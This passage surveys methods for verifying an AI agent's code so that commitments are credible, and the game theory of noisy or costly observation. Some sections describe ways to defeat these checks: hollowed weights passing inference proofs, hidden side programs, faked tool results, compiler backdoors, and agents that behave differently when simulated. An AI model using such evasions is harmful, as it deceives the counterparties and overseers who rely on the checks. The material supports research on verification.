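Checking a proof is much faster than producing one, and takes 2.4 seconds for zkLLM and 19 seconds for Sable. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a result as to compute it, and a proof for a request of 4,096 word fragments costs 6.4 cents. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a result as a fast commercial set-up takes to read the same text. This much time and money would be a heavy burden on every message an agent sends, but is trivial for a single decision with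 a lot at stake. Proving has also become faster. In 2024, zkLLM needed about 0.39 seconds per word fragment for a model with 13 billion weights. Sable needs about 0.023 seconds for a model more than twice as large, although it runs on newer hardware and doesn't hide the weights.

Spot checks take even less computation. Song's system lets the model run normally and proves only a random sample of the calculation. This catches a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, since most of the calculation would then be wrong. But with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the word fragments in every reply and still pass. That is a poor guarantee for a commitment, because changing one word in a long reply can turn cooperation into defection.

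Even a full proof covers only what it states. Sable's proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and its preferred next word fragment matches the original's 86.3% of the time, so players who rely on the proofs should inspect that version. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider with secret weights can announce a large model and fill it with weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller one. The proofs remain valid because they show that the output came from the committed weights, not that those weights match any outside model or require a certain amount of work. An opponent who has the weights can avoid this deception by recomputing the commitment from them. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) add that existing proofs cover a single calculation by the model, so a dishonest provider could still invent the results of an agent's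 web searches or other tools.

A proof doesn't predict the program's next output, so it can support a commitment only if moves without a proof don't count. For example, the contract for swapping tokens could require each player to prove that their decision came from running their published program on the text of the opponent's program. A player who secretly ran something else would have no valid proof and would get their token back. But if players can act without anyone's permission, they can produce a valid proof that their program chose to cooperate, and then defect.

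### Inspecting the running machine

Max H points out that an agent can learn what a machine is running by observation, like any other fact about the world. An inspector could read the machine's memory, reconstruct the program from it and prove what that program does. The inspector wouldn't need a signature from the manufacturer, but it would have to trust its instruments and understand the hardware well enough to know where to look. Inspection would be most practical if an AI agreed to run on a single isolated processor, but current AI systems run on many at once.

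A single inspection shows only what was running at the time. Another contributor, PaulK, suggests keeping detailed logs that the other side can check at any moment against the code and the agent's visible behaviour. PaulK adds that these checks can show that the agreed program is running, but not that it is the only one running.

To rule out other programs, the inspector would need to know how much computing power the agent has. Suppose its machines can do 100 units of work an hour and the agreed program needs 60. The inspector could demand that the agent spend the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving nothing for a hidden program. Critics in the discussion reply that the agent might know a faster way to solve the puzzles, or might have made its machines look slower than they are. The method also fails if the agent owns a computer the inspector doesn't know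 about. An agent with no spare capacity would also be vulnerable. PaulK accepts this, and thinks the method would suit only brief negotiations or very unequal parties.

### Building a new agent together

In another online discussion, Wei Dai argued that two AIs meeting for the first time could prove their source code to each other only if each rebuilt itself from scratch while the other watched. Dai suggested that they could equally well build one new AI together. They would bargain until they agreed on a decision procedure, build a machine that follows it while both monitor the work, transfer all their resources to it and shut down.

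When another participant asked for a rigorous model, Dai sketched a game. Each player sends a text to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct text. Each player may then transfer its resources to a machine, which makes all that player's moves from then on. In equilibrium, both players send the same text and transfer everything to the resulting machine, which cooperates if both have done so and defects otherwise. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, both get 2, while a player who holds back its resources faces a defecting machine and gets at most 0.

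Both sides know the new machine's code is authentic because they watched someone build it, and leftover copies of the old AIs have no resources to act with. But this works only if the old AIs transfer everything they own. A critic in the discussion with Max H objects that an agent could secretly build a second successor or fail to shut down, so the original problem returns in another form. The reply is that a rival controls the surroundings in which its machine is inspected, while neither side controls a neutral building site. That is a real advantage, but each side must now verify what the other owns, which may be no easier than verifying the other's code. Dai's model also assumes that the construction service is honest.

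If the new agent is a neural network, the two sides must also check its training, because training produces the weights. Training usually takes many steps, and according to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of a light form of training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

### Where checking stops

All these methods rely on tools, which could be compromised too. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the classic demonstration, using a compiler, a program that translates the source code programmers write into instructions for a processor. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, changed a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it inserted a secret password that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added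 a second change that made the compiler reinsert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete both changes from the source code. The source code of the compiler and the login program was now clean, but every new compiler still contained both changes.

A compiler could treat CliqueBot in the same way, translating "cooperate" as "defect" while leaving the text exactly as the programmers agreed. A suspicious opponent could translate the text with a different compiler and compare the results, which would expose the trick unless both compilers contained it. But the comparison would run on a processor that someone else had designed. Thompson warned that such tricks get harder to detect at lower levels, and that one in microcode, the built-in instructions that control a processor, would be almost impossible to find. According to a timeline on the site Unmitigated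 Risk, Google reported a flaw in February 2025 that made it possible to load malicious microcode onto AMD processors with trusted hardware features.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." No agent can meet that standard, since none has built its compiler, processor and measuring instruments entirely by itself. Every agent must therefore trust something it hasn't checked, but some things are much safer to trust than others. An agent that checks a cryptographic proof has to trust its own computer, a checking program and some mathematical assumptions, none of which the opponent controls. Even then, the software can be less sound than the theory. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers have computer-checked proofs that its protocol is sound, but have only tested the programs that implement it. An agent can also use several tools from unrelated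 makers, so that a deceiver would have to corrupt all of them.

### The price of openness

An agent that shows its code as evidence also takes risks. The reader could copy weights that were very expensive to train, then run the copy privately as often as it liked to find an argument or strange input that makes the agent give in. If the reader can alter the original or interfere with it, an agent with no other copies risks its existence.

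Methods that hide code reduce these risks, but each has limits. A TEE keeps its contents secret only from people who can't physically attack it. Solberg warns that Sable, which isn't designed for secrecy, would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. Song points out that even failed attempts to produce a proof can leak secrets, if success depends on hidden values in the calculation.

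Keeping weights secret also removes part of what made readable programs useful. A player can prove that its hidden weights led to cooperation with this opponent on this occasion. But CliqueBot deters defection because its opponent can read what it would do to a defector, and a proof about one input doesn't reveal that. The opponent could ask for more proofs, with other programs as inputs, but each would reveal only one response.

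## What is a commitment worth if it is observed with error or at a cost?

Checks on another agent's code can be wrong, and good ones are often expensive. Economists have studied the same difficulty in a simpler setting, where a leader commits to an action instead of a program, and a follower gets some evidence of that action and then responds freely. Schelling's condition that the other side must know about a commitment is delicate, because the value of the evidence depends on what the follower already expected.

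### The leader's advantage

Huck and Müller use a game based on two firms that each choose how much to produce. If the leader commits to a large output, the follower does best to produce less. The leader's large output is called S, for Stackelberg. Its smaller output is called C, for Antoine Augustin Cournot, who studied firms that choose at the same time. The follower's S is the best reply to the leader's S, and likewise for C. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

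| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader gets 1.60 more by playing C than by playing S, whatever the follower does. The follower gets 1.60 more by matching the leader's move. If they choose simultaneously, both play C, and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader can commit to S and the follower sees it, the follower matches, and the leader gets 4.80. The leader therefore gains 1.60 from the commitment, and the follower loses 2.40.

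### Why the slightest noise matters

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance that the follower sees the leader's move incorrectly eliminates the advantage of moving first. The result concerns pure-strategy equilibria, in which neither player randomises.

Suppose the follower sees a signal, s or c, that misreports the leader's action with probability ε. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is then the one from the simultaneous game, in which both play C. There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. In equilibrium the follower's expectations are correct, so the follower would be certain that the leader had played S, would treat the signal c as an error, and would play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and get 6.40. If the leader always plays C, the follower plays C after either signal, and the leader has no reason to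 change.

It makes no difference whether ε is one in ten or one in a million. If observation is even slightly imperfect, a follower who is certain of S can always attribute a signal of C to error, but would have to accept that the expectation was wrong if observation were perfect.

More generally, the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes with noise are exactly those of the simultaneous game, provided the follower always has a single best reply. How much noise hurts the leader therefore depends on the base game. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag is already an equilibrium, so it remains possible with noise. So does the outcome in Chicken where the leader insists and the follower yields. But the leader can no longer guarantee these outcomes. In the stag hunt, for example, a follower who is certain that the leader will hunt a hare can dismiss a "stag" signal as an error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma,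 committing to a single action is worthless even without noise.

### An equilibrium that keeps most of the advantage

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. If the leader sometimes plays C, the signal c might be correct, so the follower has a reason to pay attention to it.

In Huck and Müller's game, let the leader play S with probability 1 − ε. There are two ways for the follower to see c:

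- The leader plays S and the signal is wrong, with probability (1 − ε)ε.
- The leader plays C and the signal is right, with probability ε(1 − ε).

These are equal, so after c the follower thinks S and C equally likely. Matching either one is worth 1.60, which makes the follower indifferent between the two replies. After s, the leader has almost certainly played S, so the follower also plays S.

The leader must also be indifferent, or they would not randomise. Let q be the probability that the follower plays S after seeing c. The follower then plays S with probability (1 − ε) + εq if the leader plays S, and with probability ε + (1 − ε)q if the leader plays C. The difference is

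(1 − 2ε)(1 − q).

The follower's playing S is worth 3.20 to the leader, while choosing S instead of C costs the leader 1.60. The two balance if the difference is one half, which gives

q = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

When 1% of signals are wrong, the follower plays S after 49% of c signals, and the leader averages 4.78. At 10%, the figures are 37.5% and 4.60, so the leader still keeps 1.40 of the 1.60 that a perfectly visible commitment would add. The formula holds for error rates up to 25%.

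Another mixed equilibrium is close to the simultaneous outcome. In it, the leader plays S only with probability ε and, with 10% noise, gets just 3.40. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria to argue for the one that is better for the leader. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends part of the reply to games with many leaders and followers. Unless payoffs happen to coincide, when the noise is small there is an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes that sequential reasoning supports without noise.

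Ordinary mistakes can have a similar effect to the leader's deliberate mixing, which may seem contrived because the leader plays C exactly as often as the signal is wrong and gains nothing by keeping to those odds. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, cite a result by Brigitte Adolph that commitment regains its value if players also make mistakes in carrying out their choices. Suppose a leader who means to play S plays C by accident 2% of the time, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who sees c should then think it about 67% likely that the leader really played C, and should respond with C. Because the follower now responds to the signal, the leader does best by trying to play S. For this to work in Huck and Müller's game, the leader's mistakes must be more common than errors in the signal.

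### What students did with the envelopes

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1998. They assigned 40 students to each of three treatments, with no noise, 1% noise and 10% noise. Half were leaders and half were followers, and everyone played five rounds against different, anonymous opponents.

In the treatments with noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. The leader then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower responded to what was written there and opened the envelope only afterwards. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose S.

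| Noise | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

With 10% noise, most leaders began with C, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but moved towards S as they gained experience. With 1% noise, all but one chose S by the end. Without noise, fewer leaders chose S over time. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom, since many of the leaders who switched to C had done well with S and had no obvious reason to change.

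To see how play with 10% noise would develop, Huck and Müller ran another session with 22 students and ten rounds. Of the 11 leaders, three chose S in the first round, ten in the second and six in the third. In each of the last three rounds, nine chose S and the same two chose C. Those two said C felt less risky because it avoided the lowest payoff of 1.60.

The leaders succeeded because followers treated the signal as if it were the leader's action. Bagwell's equilibrium requires followers to play C even after seeing s, but they did so in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% when they saw the leader's actual choice of S. If this was a mistake, it was a small one. When every leader plays S and 1% of signals are wrong, a follower who believes every signal loses an average of 0.016 marks a round, so followers have little reason to become more sceptical with experience.

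The experiment is good evidence against Bagwell's equilibrium as a prediction of how experienced people play this game, but weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium. The leaders' final choices are statistically consistent with playing S with probability 1 − ε, but they also fit a simpler account, in which followers believe what they see and most leaders take advantage of that. The two accounts differ mainly in how followers respond to the signal c, which few of them saw after play had settled down.

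### What a population would learn

Oechssler and Schlag ask which equilibrium a large population would reach if people gradually adopted more successful strategies. The answer depends on how people learn, but it often supports Bagwell's conclusion. Their payoffs differ from Huck and Müller's only in scale and in constants that don't affect the best replies.

In one family of models, strategies that earn more spread smoothly through a very large population. If a large enough share of the population already plays the simultaneous equilibrium, everyone else moves to it too, and the share needed does not approach the whole population as the noise shrinks. The stability of the mixed equilibrium near S depends on the model. Under the standard one, the replicator dynamic, a population that starts near this equilibrium stays near it but may circle around it forever.

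In other models, people in a finite population occasionally experiment at random. If there are more than 1/ε players in each role and experiments are very rare, the population spends almost all its time at the simultaneous equilibrium. A single experimenter cannot move it away from that equilibrium, but a series of single experiments can bring it there from anywhere else.

The leader's advantage clearly survives only if people continually switch to the best reply to what the whole population is doing. If they do and the noise is small, almost every starting point leads to the mixed equilibrium near S. Oechssler and Schlag consider this behavior unrealistic because it requires knowing exactly how common each strategy is, while real people see only a sample.

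This seems to conflict with the experiment. With 10% noise, the result for the model with random experiments requires more than 10 players in each role. Huck and Müller had 20 in one session and 11 in the other, yet play moved towards S. But the model describes where a population ends up after a very long time, and the students played for at most ten rounds. They also arrived with a habit of believing signals, which the models don't assume.

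### Paying to look

Observation can also be accurate but costly. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that this has much the same effect as noise. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do and won't pay any cost, however small, to confirm it. The leader knows the follower won't look, and so has no reason to keep to S. Here too, a mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's advantage if the cost of looking is small enough.

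In some games the leader lacks even that option. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, study contests in which two sides, such as rival lobbyists seeking a licence, spend money to win a prize. Suppose the licence is worth 2 to one side and 1 to the other, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If they spend simultaneously, the stronger side spends 0.44 and the weaker side 0.22, and the stronger side gains 0.89 on average. If the stronger side can visibly spend 1 in advance, the weaker side gives up and the stronger side gains 1.

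Suppose the weaker side has to pay a small fee to see what the stronger side has spent. If it expects the stronger side to spend 1, it will stay out without looking. The stronger side could then win the licence with a token sum, so the weaker side should not have expected 1. Looking could be worth the fee if the stronger side randomised its spending, but the stronger side won't do so, because exactly one level of spending is best for any given belief about its rival. Every equilibrium therefore has the same spending as the simultaneous contest, however small the fee.

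If the follower can observe the result of the leader's effort instead of the effort itself, the leader keeps the full value of moving first, even when the follower has to pay a small fee to look. Morgan and Várdy give the example of a long jumper who sees how far a rival has jumped. Luck also affects the distance, so even a jumper who knows exactly how hard the rival tried learns something by looking, which makes a small fee worth paying.

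In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy extend the negative result to standard models of firms that compete on quantity or price. They also find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, for example if they usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that all these negative results rely on the follower being completely certain of something they haven't seen. In practice, a follower will have at least slight doubts about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, and will pay something for information. The objection is persuasive when information costs very little. But slight doubts justify only a small payment, so the follower may still skip an expensive check.

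Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also examine a follower who either sees the leader's action perfectly or sees nothing, while the leader knows only the probability p that the follower can see. With Huck and Müller's payoffs, suppose a follower who sees nothing assumes S. A leader who plays S gets 4.80. One who switches to C gets 3.20 if the follower can see and 6.40 if not, for an average of 6.40 − 3.20p. Playing S is therefore an equilibrium whenever p is at least one half, with no randomising. (In the example that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use, with different payoffs, p must be at least three-quarters.)

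So a follower who sees nothing 40% of the time can sustain the leader's commitment in a pure-strategy equilibrium, but one who gets a false signal 1% of the time cannot. The first follower knows that any C they see is real. This is a reason to design checks that sometimes give no answer rather than checks that sometimes give a wrong one.

### Paying to simulate

In a program game, each program reads the other at no cost. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) consider games in which only one player can find out what the other will do, by simulating them at a cost.

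In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told the AI to defect, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks away.

Now Bobble shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to hire a programmer, for $7,000, who can run it in isolation and see what it will do. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. There is, however, an equilibrium in which both randomise. In thousands of dollars, with d as the probability that Bobble defects:

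- Trusting blindly brings Alice 25(1 − d) − 100d.
- Simulating first, and trusting only if the AI will cooperate, brings her 25(1 − d) − 7.

These are equal when d is 7%. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 by defecting against blind trust, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Alice still loses her savings about 1.2% of the time, when she trusts blindly and Bobble defects.

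Alice simulates five times in six at any cost between zero and $20,000, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble defects less often when simulation costs less. At a cost of $1,000, it defects only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. But the bad equilibrium remains. If Alice expects Bobble to cooperate less than 28% of the time, even a $7,000 simulation isn't worth buying, and she walks away.

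Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated, simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as it reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount. Simulation doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to whatever the other player does.

Simulation can even hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a business that would earn them 100 each, and the first would protect the profits with a password. Without simulation, the second wouldn't try to guess the password, since a wrong guess means jail. With simulation at little cost, the second could learn the password and steal the money. The first foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

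These results assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate, down to the outcome of any random choice. They also assume that the AI can't behave differently when someone is simulating it. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

### Contracts that nobody else sees

Like the divorcing spouses, a player can commit through an agent, here one whose contract rewards acting in a certain way. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that if everyone can see the contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome of a game can become the only equilibrium that survives sequential reasoning.

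Contracts are usually private, though. Suppose the leader in Huck and Müller's game hires an agent and claims to have ordered them to play S. If the follower believed this, the leader would do better by secretly ordering C. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that hidden contracts leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort as the employer. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. For example, terms meant to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent to a course of action.

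Hiring someone can itself also be informative. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which a proposer makes either a low offer, which would give the proposer 5 and the responder 1, or a high offer, which would give the proposer 1 and the responder 5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder acting alone would accept a low offer, so the proposer makes one.

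Suppose instead that the responder can hire an agent at a total cost of 1. A tough contract pays the agent only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. A weak contract pays for accepting either. The proposer can see the agent but not the contract. A low offer brings the proposer 5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer always brings 1. The proposer should therefore make a high offer if the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough.

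In one equilibrium, the responder doesn't hire an agent because the proposer would assume that any agent was weak. Koçkesen and Ok find this assumption unreasonable. A weak agent gets the responder nothing they couldn't get without one, so a responder who pays for an agent has presumably chosen a tough one. A proposer who reasons this way makes a high offer, and the responder gets 4 instead of 1. Koçkesen and Ok prove a similar result for a broad class of games in which players take turns, as long as the agent is cheap enough.

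The result depends on the assumption that the responder cannot renegotiate. After a low offer, the responder would gain 1 by paying the agent to accept it, and a proposer who expected this would make a low offer. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) find in *Unobserved Delegation* that the benefits of hidden delegation also depend on whether the employer gives the agent instructions or incentives, whether the situation might recur, and how likely the other side is to discover the arrangement.

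## How much must one program know about another for cooperation to hold?

A leader's commitment can lose its value if the follower has even a slight chance of misreading it. Two programs that read each other can tolerate far more error, as long as neither can mistake a defector for a cooperator.

Suppose two programmers each submit a program that cooperates if it reads its opponent as a conditional cooperator and otherwise defects. Each reading is independently wrong with probability ε. When two of these programs meet, each cooperates with probability 1 − ε. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so each programmer averages

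3(1 − ε) − (1 − ε) = 2(1 − ε).

If one programmer switches to a program that always defects, the opponent's program misclassifies it as a conditional cooperator with probability ε, so the switch gives an expected payoff of 3ε. Keeping the conditional program is at least as good whenever 3ε ≤ 2(1 − ε), so cooperation holds up to an error rate of 40%. At an error rate of 10%, the conditional program's expected payoff is 1.8, compared with 0.3 for always defecting.

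Accepting a defector threatens the equilibrium more than the programs failing to recognise each other. If they fail to recognise each other with probability a, and accept a plain defector with probability b, they are in equilibrium when 3b ≤ 2(1 − a). They can accept up to two-thirds of defectors if they always recognise each other. If they never accept a defector, they could fail to recognise each other 99% of the time and still be in equilibrium, although their average payoff would be only 0.02.

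However, this tolerance only applies to defectors that look like defectors. Suppose a programmer writes a program that looks exactly like a conditional cooperator but always defects. The opponent cooperates with probability 1 − ε, so the imitator earns 3(1 − ε), which is 1.5 times what the honest program earns. The imitator earns more at every error rate below 100%, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium at any of them. Reading appearances more accurately increases the imitator's advantage, which is 1 − ε.

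An imperfect imitation is less of a threat. If it passes with probability m, its expected payoff is 3m, so at an error rate of 10% cooperation survives if m is at most 0.6. Cooperation therefore depends on the error rate against the best available imitation, which may be much higher than the rate against ordinary defectors.

### Gauthier's translucent people

Gauthier faced a similar problem, because people can't see each other's dispositions clearly. He calls people "translucent" because others can still often predict what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

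Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let q be the probability that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit a constrained one, and let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. With the running payoffs, a constrained maximiser averages 2rp − (1 − r)q and a straightforward maximiser averages 3rq. Gauthier's condition in *Morals by Agreement* for choosing to be a constrained maximiser then becomes

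p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

The first term compares the payoff of 3 from exploiting a cooperator with the payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation. The second term grows as constrained maximisers become rarer, because more of the people they meet are potential exploiters.

This leaves out the case in which two constrained maximisers meet and only one recognises the other. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, one then gets 3 and the other −1, an average of 1, so the case counts as half a success. With independent errors, p becomes (1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε), which equals 1 − ε, and q is ε. The table shows how much error Gauthier's condition then allows.

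| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 10% | 6 | 14% |
| 1% | 51 | 1.9% |

The limit in the first row is the same as for the two programs. The other rows show that when conditional cooperators are rare among defectors, they must judge character much more accurately. With an error rate of 10%, conditional cooperation does better than defection once more than about 6% of the population practises it. At 30%, the share must exceed 37.5%.

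Gauthier's critics object to treating that share as given. Franssen argues that the reasoning applies only to one person entering a population that follows simple rules instead of choosing rationally. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, objects that Gauthier has each agent take the others' dispositions as fixed, when a fully transparent agent may think they depend on its own. *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?* (Roh 2005) concludes that rational agents would not necessarily choose to be constrained maximisers.

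These objections only slightly weaken the claim that cooperation is an equilibrium of a program game, since an equilibrium requires only that each program be a best reply to the other. They are stronger against the claim that rational players will reach that equilibrium. Always defecting is also a best reply to itself, and Gauthier's condition doesn't determine which of the two equilibria a population starts near.

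The condition also fails if straightforward maximisers learn to look exactly like constrained ones, because q then rises until it equals p. With p/q at 1, no share of constrained maximisers is large enough to meet the condition.

### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about the problem of imitation. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. A belief is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A transparency map, written τ, determines which belief a player's program receives when the opponent submits a given program.

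If the map always gives certainty about the opponent's actual program, this is the ordinary program game. If it gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, a program can't respond to the opponent's choice, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. Most realistic cases are in between. For example, a player may be able to question an AI model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it.

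An undetectable deviation is a change in what one's program does that leaves everything the opponent observes unchanged. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π they might submit, every belief μ their program might receive and every action x, there is a program ρ that meets two conditions:

- The opponent's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π.
- If ρ receives μ, it plays x.

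The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has exactly the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the base game. In a pure equilibrium of the program game, each player submits one program without randomizing.

1. Take any pure equilibrium, and call the resulting actions a₁ and a₂. Let x be the first player's best reply to a₂ in the base game.
2. The first player has undetectable deviations, so they could submit a program that looks the same as their current one but plays x in this encounter.
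3. The second player's program would receive the same belief as before, and would still play a₂. The first player would therefore get the payoff from x against a₂.
4. In equilibrium this switch can't be an improvement, so a₁ must already be a best reply to a₂. The same argument applies to the second player, so a₁ and a₂ are an equilibrium of the base game.

Every pure equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium at any level of transparency. The players can submit programs that ignore their input and play the equilibrium actions, and neither player gains by switching programs alone.

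In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player has undetectable deviations. By the first three steps, that player must defect in any pure equilibrium. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating and could do better by submitting a program that always defects.

Counting programs can show that a player lacks undetectable deviations. If the player had them, every group of programs that the opponent can't tell apart would contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, there could be at most four such groups, so an opponent who can sort the programs into five or more groups can detect at least some deviations. Sorting them this way requires far less than full knowledge of the code.

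Even programs that can detect deviations must use that information well for cooperation to hold. Experiments by Duclaux and colleagues illustrate how programs can fail to do so.

### Eight programs at full transparency

The experiments use the running payoffs and a library of eight programs:

- CooperateBot and DefectBot always take the action in their name.
- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's action.
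- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against anything that would cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them.
- DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs about their opponent.

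When each program knows exactly which opponent it faces, the game has 21 extreme equilibria, which form three groups. Every other equilibrium is a mixture of extreme ones.

| What happens | Probability that both cooperate | Average payoff to each player | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1 | 2 | Both submit DupocBot |
| Partial cooperation | 11/18 | 3/2 | Both pick CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third and EBot a sixth |
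| Full defection | 0 | 0 | Both submit DefectBot |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can also be played in them, but they can't sustain cooperation without DupocBot because other programs exploit them. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot. OBot exploits TitForTatBot, which checks only whether its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, as OBot does.

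Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, the survivors were DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which all cooperate with one another and so earn the same payoff, so none displaces the others.

### The same programs with partial information

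To study partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a caution level. A program cooperates if the probability that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with under certainty is, by its own beliefs, at least that level. Suppose DupocBot assigns probability 0.7 to its opponent being DupocBot, 0.2 to TitForTatBot and 0.1 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 0.9, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but defects at 0.95.

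The beliefs spread some probability from the true opponent to programs that resemble it. One version measures resemblance by behaviour, counting how many of the eight opponents the two programs would treat differently. The other compares the structure of their code. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, or three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits.

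In the behavioural version with a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
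| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency. Programs that demand certainty cooperate only at full transparency, because at any lower level they assign some probability to facing DefectBot. Above the threshold, every simulated population reaches full cooperation, even though mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Below it, almost all populations end in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of the behavioural version, they instead cycle endlessly among four programs, and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

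These thresholds depend on the programs as well as on the information. A program's distance from itself is zero, so these beliefs always give the true opponent the highest probability. At any transparency above zero, a program that acted on the most likely candidate would identify its opponent correctly every time. The eight programs instead only add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution level. No player can deviate undetectably at these levels of transparency, but cooperation still fails below the threshold because the programs use too little of the information they receive.

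The choice of library matters too. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis at full transparency with seven, ten and twelve programs, and found the same three levels of mutual cooperation. But with ten programs, only 97.5% of the simulated populations reached full cooperation. One of the added programs, DupocTrollBot, defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else, including DefectBot. DefectBot therefore gets 3 from it while DupocBot gets 0, which can keep DupocBot rare for a very long time. Duclaux and colleagues did not test the other libraries at partial transparency.

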